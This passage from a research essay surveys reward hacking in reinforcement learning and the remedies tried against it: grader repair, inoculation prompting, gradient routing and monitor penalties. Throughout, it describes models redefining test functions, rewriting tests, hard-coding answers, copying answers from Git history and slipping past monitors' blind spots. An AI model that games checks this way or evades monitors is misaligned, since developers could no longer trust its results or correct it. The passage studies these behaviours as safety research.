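In the third test, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Written metagaming is very rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures come from different models, so they can't be compared.

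METR raises the same difficulty about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because evaluators' ability to see this misconduct suggests they would also detect worse misconduct. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

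## Can training keep varied flaws from teaching a common lesson?

If a developer finds a flaw in a grader and repairs it, the exploit stops earning reward. This solves the problem if the model has learned only that exploit, but if it has learned something about that kind of flaw, most of what it learned still applies after the repair.

*Steering RL Training*, by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, contains a small example. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose prompts said that a function called run_tests would check the answer. The model's program could redefine that function, though nobody told it so. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat this way in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it cheated in about 79%, and in another 14% it solved the problem but redefined the function anyway. The training prompts always used the name run_tests,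 while the test prompts used names chosen at random from a list of ten similar ones. The model had therefore learned to redefine whatever function did the checking, and renaming the function would not have stopped it.

### Repairing graders and adding sound tasks

Fixing the grader completely works if it happens early enough. The same researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on the same problems without the loophole, and it almost never cheated. A fix before training works against nearly every part of the lesson because no exploit earns reward. The exception is attention to tests, which honest successes can also strengthen.

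The difficulty is finding the flaws. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that earned reward by recovering finished answers instead of writing them. They read a fix from a project's Git history (its record of past changes), copied a function from leftover build files, and took code from a parallel source folder. Their developers deleted the revealing history, the build files, the installed copies and the parallel folders, and protected the test files so that the models' changes to them couldn't affect the score. In effect, they were trying to remove every copy of the answer that a model could reach, but they could only remove the copies they thought to look for.

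A model that had already learned to look for copies would still look, and would find any that the developers had missed. Further training would weaken the habit only if looking reduced the model's reward. Repairs during training can even strengthen the habit because only a model that keeps searching keeps finding exploits that work, as with the simulated regulations.

Adding tasks with sound graders can lower the share of flawed graders below the threshold at which looking for errors is worthwhile. The earlier calculation put that threshold at 20%, or about 3% with a visible cue. Nobody seems to have measured the real threshold by varying the proportion of hackable tasks in reinforcement learning and testing the model on new exploits. The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and concerns broad misbehaviour rather than exploits.

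Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat answers. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the bad examples, GPT-4o did so 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. Some misalignment appeared even at 5% insecure code.

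Making the good and bad examples more alike didn't remove the effect. In a second dataset, the recipes contained poison only if they also contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o answered general questions normally but gave misaligned answers to as many as 8.7% of similar questions about fishing or the sea. Training on the good recipes had limited the misalignment to those topics.

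The same can happen with exploits. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a very small model to sort lists of numbers, using a grader that also rewarded copying the list unsorted on half of the prompts. When they removed the instruction that marked the correctly graded prompts, the model copied on those too and never learned to sort, even though half the prompts were graded correctly. Copying was much easier than sorting for a model of that size, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

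Most experiments on transfer, including the GPT-3.5 Turbo study and Yudelson and Ivanov's, have used at least that large a share of hackable tasks, far above the 4% to 9% rate of overly lenient tests in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. If the habit develops only when a large share of graders are flawed, the experiments may overstate how much of it ordinary training produces. If a visible cue is enough to sustain it, as in the insecure-code mixtures, ordinary training could produce a habit that appears only on tasks that resemble the flawed ones.

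### Giving permission during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy for cases where better grading is too expensive or impossible. The developer instructs the model in each training prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves out that instruction when using the trained model. According to a summary on Anthropic's research blog, they tested this in four settings with supervised fine-tuning.

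Suppose a model games the tests in 1% of attempts. Telling it that gaming the tests is fine might raise the rate to 90% before any training. Reinforcement learning then rewards the exploits and raises the rate to 99%, a shift of 2.4 in log-odds. Without the permission, training would have to move the model from 1% to 99%, a shift of 9.2. Even if the full shift of 2.4 carried over to prompts without the permission, the model would cheat on them in 10% of attempts instead of 99%. It should cheat less than that, because part of what it learned applies only when it has permission.

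A model that has permission to exploit a grader error is following an instruction when it does so. Without permission, it earns reward by going against what the user evidently wants, and training may strengthen a general willingness to do that. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour out of the prompts that a model normally sees.

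Of the things that might carry over from training, inoculation therefore acts on the model's reluctance to exploit grader errors and its reading of the request. It shouldn't reduce the model's skill at exploits or its tendency to search for errors, because the model practises exploits more than it otherwise would. *Shallow Beliefs* points out that the added prompt can speed up reward hacking.

The best-known results come from an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Yudelson and Ivanov report that three mitigations worked there: preventing the reward hacking, varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculation prompting was the most reliable. Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but the cheating didn't spread into broader misconduct.

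A model can still misbehave in some contexts after safety training. Dubiński and colleagues say this happened with Anthropic's model after its later training with human feedback. They found the same in their own models, which they fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful chat examples. These models could pass standard tests yet give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tried a related approach called character training, which teaches a model a consistent set of values. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B still learned to hack through reinforcement learning on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments.

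Later tests of inoculation in reinforcement learning have given mixed results.

| Study | Model | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Llama 3.3 70B | Cheating reached about 100% in training, but broad misconduct stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | The model learned to cheat under all six prompts tested, with no clear reduction in misconduct |
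| *Countdown-Code* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Cheating was close to 100% with the added sentence and almost disappeared without it |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | Modest protection, which varied a lot between runs and came at some cost to performance |

The first two studies used similar methods, so their disagreement is hard to explain. *Shallow Beliefs* averaged five runs for each condition. Golechha and colleagues made one run per prompt, with a training setting that they later found tends to reduce misalignment on its own.

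The permission is especially hard to word when flaws are varied. A developer can't name an exploit that nobody has discovered, so the instruction has to be general. *Steering RL Training* warns that spelling out the loophole greatly reduces how far the protection generalises. General wording doesn't always work either. In *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a forum post about fine-tuning on realistic reward hacks, none of the prompts the writer tried cleanly reduced misalignment.

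The permission can also become a cue for misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models misbehaved when a prompt contained the original instruction or one of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Anthropic's models probably learn from their own reasoning, so the effect may be smaller in them.

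### A removable part of the network

Most of these tests measured broad misconduct or the exploit from training. The study by Ward and colleagues is more useful here because it also measured an exploit that was impossible in training. Their method, gradient routing, is meant to control where in the network a model learns to cheat, not to stop it from learning to cheat.

The researchers froze Qwen3-8B's original weights and added two small groups of neurons to each layer. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flagged some of the cheating. Flagged attempts updated only one group, the removable part, at twice the usual strength. All other attempts updated both groups. The monitor never altered the reward, so the model gained no extra reward by hiding its cheating from the monitor. After training, the researchers deleted the removable part.

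The training task was the number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, in which a model can rewrite the test to accept anything, delete one of the puzzle's rules, or swap in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the rewritten tests. The model cheated in 4.7% of attempts at the start because the researchers had fine-tuned it on the original study's solutions, some of which involve cheating. To keep the rest of the network useful, they also trained the model on ordinary LeetCode programming problems with the removable part switched off.

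They then tested the model on a hackable version of LeetCode, where it could write a program that returned the answers to the visible tests. That exploit doesn't exist in the puzzle, which has no hidden tests for a program to fail.

| Training | Tests that always pass | Hard-coded answers | All exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial fine-tuning | 0.0% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| Puzzle, no remedy | 19.2% | 31.2% | 62.9% |
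| Puzzle, inoculation prompt | 0.5% | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Puzzle, penalty for flagged attempts | 0.4% | 28.8% | 39.3% |
| Puzzle, gradient routing, both parts on | 3.2% | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| Puzzle, gradient routing, removable part deleted | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Sound LeetCode problems only | 0.1% | 7.2% | 8.8% |

With the removable part in place, the model used exploits in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model, and most were of a type it had never practised on the puzzle. Deleting the part reduced the rate to 9.9%. The removable part therefore contained both the trick of rewriting tests and whatever produced the hard-coding, as the additive model would predict if both drew on a shared direction u.

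The eight training runs varied widely around the 39.6% average, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points, so typical runs fell between about 25% and 55%. The average is still clearly above the starting rate, since its standard error is about 5 points. On HumanEval the average was 8.7% with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so some runs probably cheated little more than the starting model's 1.4%. After deletion the runs varied little, with a standard deviation of 1 point on LeetCode.

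The shared component also seems narrow. As in the *Countdown-Code* study, the test prompts copied the puzzle's layout. When the researchers tried five prompts that differed more from it, hard-coding persisted in only one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the model's cheating rate stayed within about 2 points of the starting model's. The tests were also in the prompt, so the model didn't have to look for anything. The component could be a lower reluctance to cheat, or a tendency to do whatever makes a visible test pass, without any habit of examining graders.

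Training the rest of the network on sound LeetCode problems may also have helped keep the cheating rate low after deletion. But the complete model had the same training and still cheated on LeetCode, so that training can't explain the effect of the removable part.

Inoculation worked much less well on the new exploit. It almost eliminated test rewriting, but the hard-coding rate was still 23.0%, nearly three times the starting rate. That average comes from only three runs, with a standard error of 7.8 points, so the remaining rise could be chance. The rise still fits the idea that permitting one exploit doesn't fully prevent the model from learning the more general lesson.

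Whether gradient routing would work on unrelated flaws depends on how it prevents undetected exploits. In the puzzle, the model probably never developed them because it was already earning full reward by rewriting tests and had little reason to explore further. That wouldn't happen with an essay and a quiz, since a model that pads its essays gains nothing on the quiz. For routing to work there, the removable part would have to absorb the undetected exploits because it had already learned something they share with the detected ones. Ward and colleagues say that their evidence for such absorption is weak, and that routing can fail when what the removable part learns doesn't extend to the undetected exploits. In one of their toy tasks, when they swapped which exploits the monitor could see, the model still cheated about 60% of the time after they deleted the removable part. The method would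 therefore work best against a general habit and worst against a set of separate tricks.

A second experiment used more varied exploits. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models working on coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked it to cheat. After routing, it cheated on none of them. An untrained copy cheated on about 30%, as did a copy trained on records with all the cheating removed. A copy with the same added parts but no routing cheated on about 80%. The labelled records were a random sample, so they probably contained the same kinds of exploit as the rest, and the researchers trained only one copy for each method. Even so, the routed model didn't cheat on new tasks, which suggests that the removable part held more than solutions to the training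 tasks.

### Penalties and the question of restraint

The most direct remedy is to take away reward when a monitor detects an exploit. This could make a model less likely to cheat in general, or the model could learn which exploits the monitor catches and keep using the others.

If the monitor catches every exploit, a model that has learned to avoid exploits in general looks the same as one that avoids only those that get punished. In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing the cheating that a perfect monitor detected kept it at about 0%, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper from the same project, adds medical conversations that partly reward flattery. It reports that the best remedies kept cheating from rising significantly without hurting performance. Neither result can show that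 a model would pass up an exploit that goes unpunished, because every exploit was punished.

Imperfect monitors make the difference visible. Suppose the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, and the monitor is right in a share a of cases, with errors at random. A working exploit earns 1 − a on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns s − (1 − a), because the monitor sometimes flags it wrongly. Cheating pays when

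s < 2(1 − a)

With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating raises the model's expected reward only on problems it solves less than 20% of the time. When the researchers simulated such a monitor, the model learned to cheat in one run, and the average cheating rate across runs was 15%.

A monitor with a fixed blind spot is much weaker, however often it is right, because an exploit in the blind spot earns full reward every time. When Ward and colleagues penalised rewriting the tests on the puzzle, the model stopped doing that and instead deleted the puzzle's rule in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. Developers who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

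The LeetCode results suggest that the model had learned to avoid one exploit, and that this avoidance didn't spread to other exploits as the cheating had. It almost never used the penalised exploit there, even though it was not being monitored, so it wasn't simply avoiding the exploit when it might be caught. But it hard-coded answers in 28.8% of attempts, and replaced the tests with different ones in 9.6%, compared with 1.7% for the starting model. The comparison rests on only three runs, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points for the hard-coding rate.

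A penalty might also strengthen the habit it is supposed to remove. The monitor is another grader with its own flaws, so a model that works out what the monitor misses can get more reward than one that doesn't. Training with many monitors that have unrelated blind spots would add to the variety of flawed graders. Nobody has tested whether this makes models search more for grader errors.

If flagged attempts are discarded, training neither rewards nor punishes anything the monitor catches. In *Steering RL Training*, this was slightly less effective than a penalty, even with a perfect monitor. Cheating rose to 0.9% because the model still earned reward for correct answers in which it had also redefined the checking function. As in the experiment with honest solutions, training strengthened the preparation for an exploit without ever rewarding the exploit itself.

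It may therefore be better to penalize whatever comes before the exploit. One monitor in the study was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only about 80% accurate during training, yet a penalty based on it reduced cheating to 0%, while some cheating remained with the 90% accurate monitor that made random errors. The researchers suggest the probe may have detected precursors of cheating. If different exploits share those precursors, such a penalty could act on the common lesson. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor, which also reads internal activity, reduced different kinds of exploit, which is consistent with this idea. But earlier work has shown that models can learn to evade probes under enough training pressure, so this approach could also end in selectivity.
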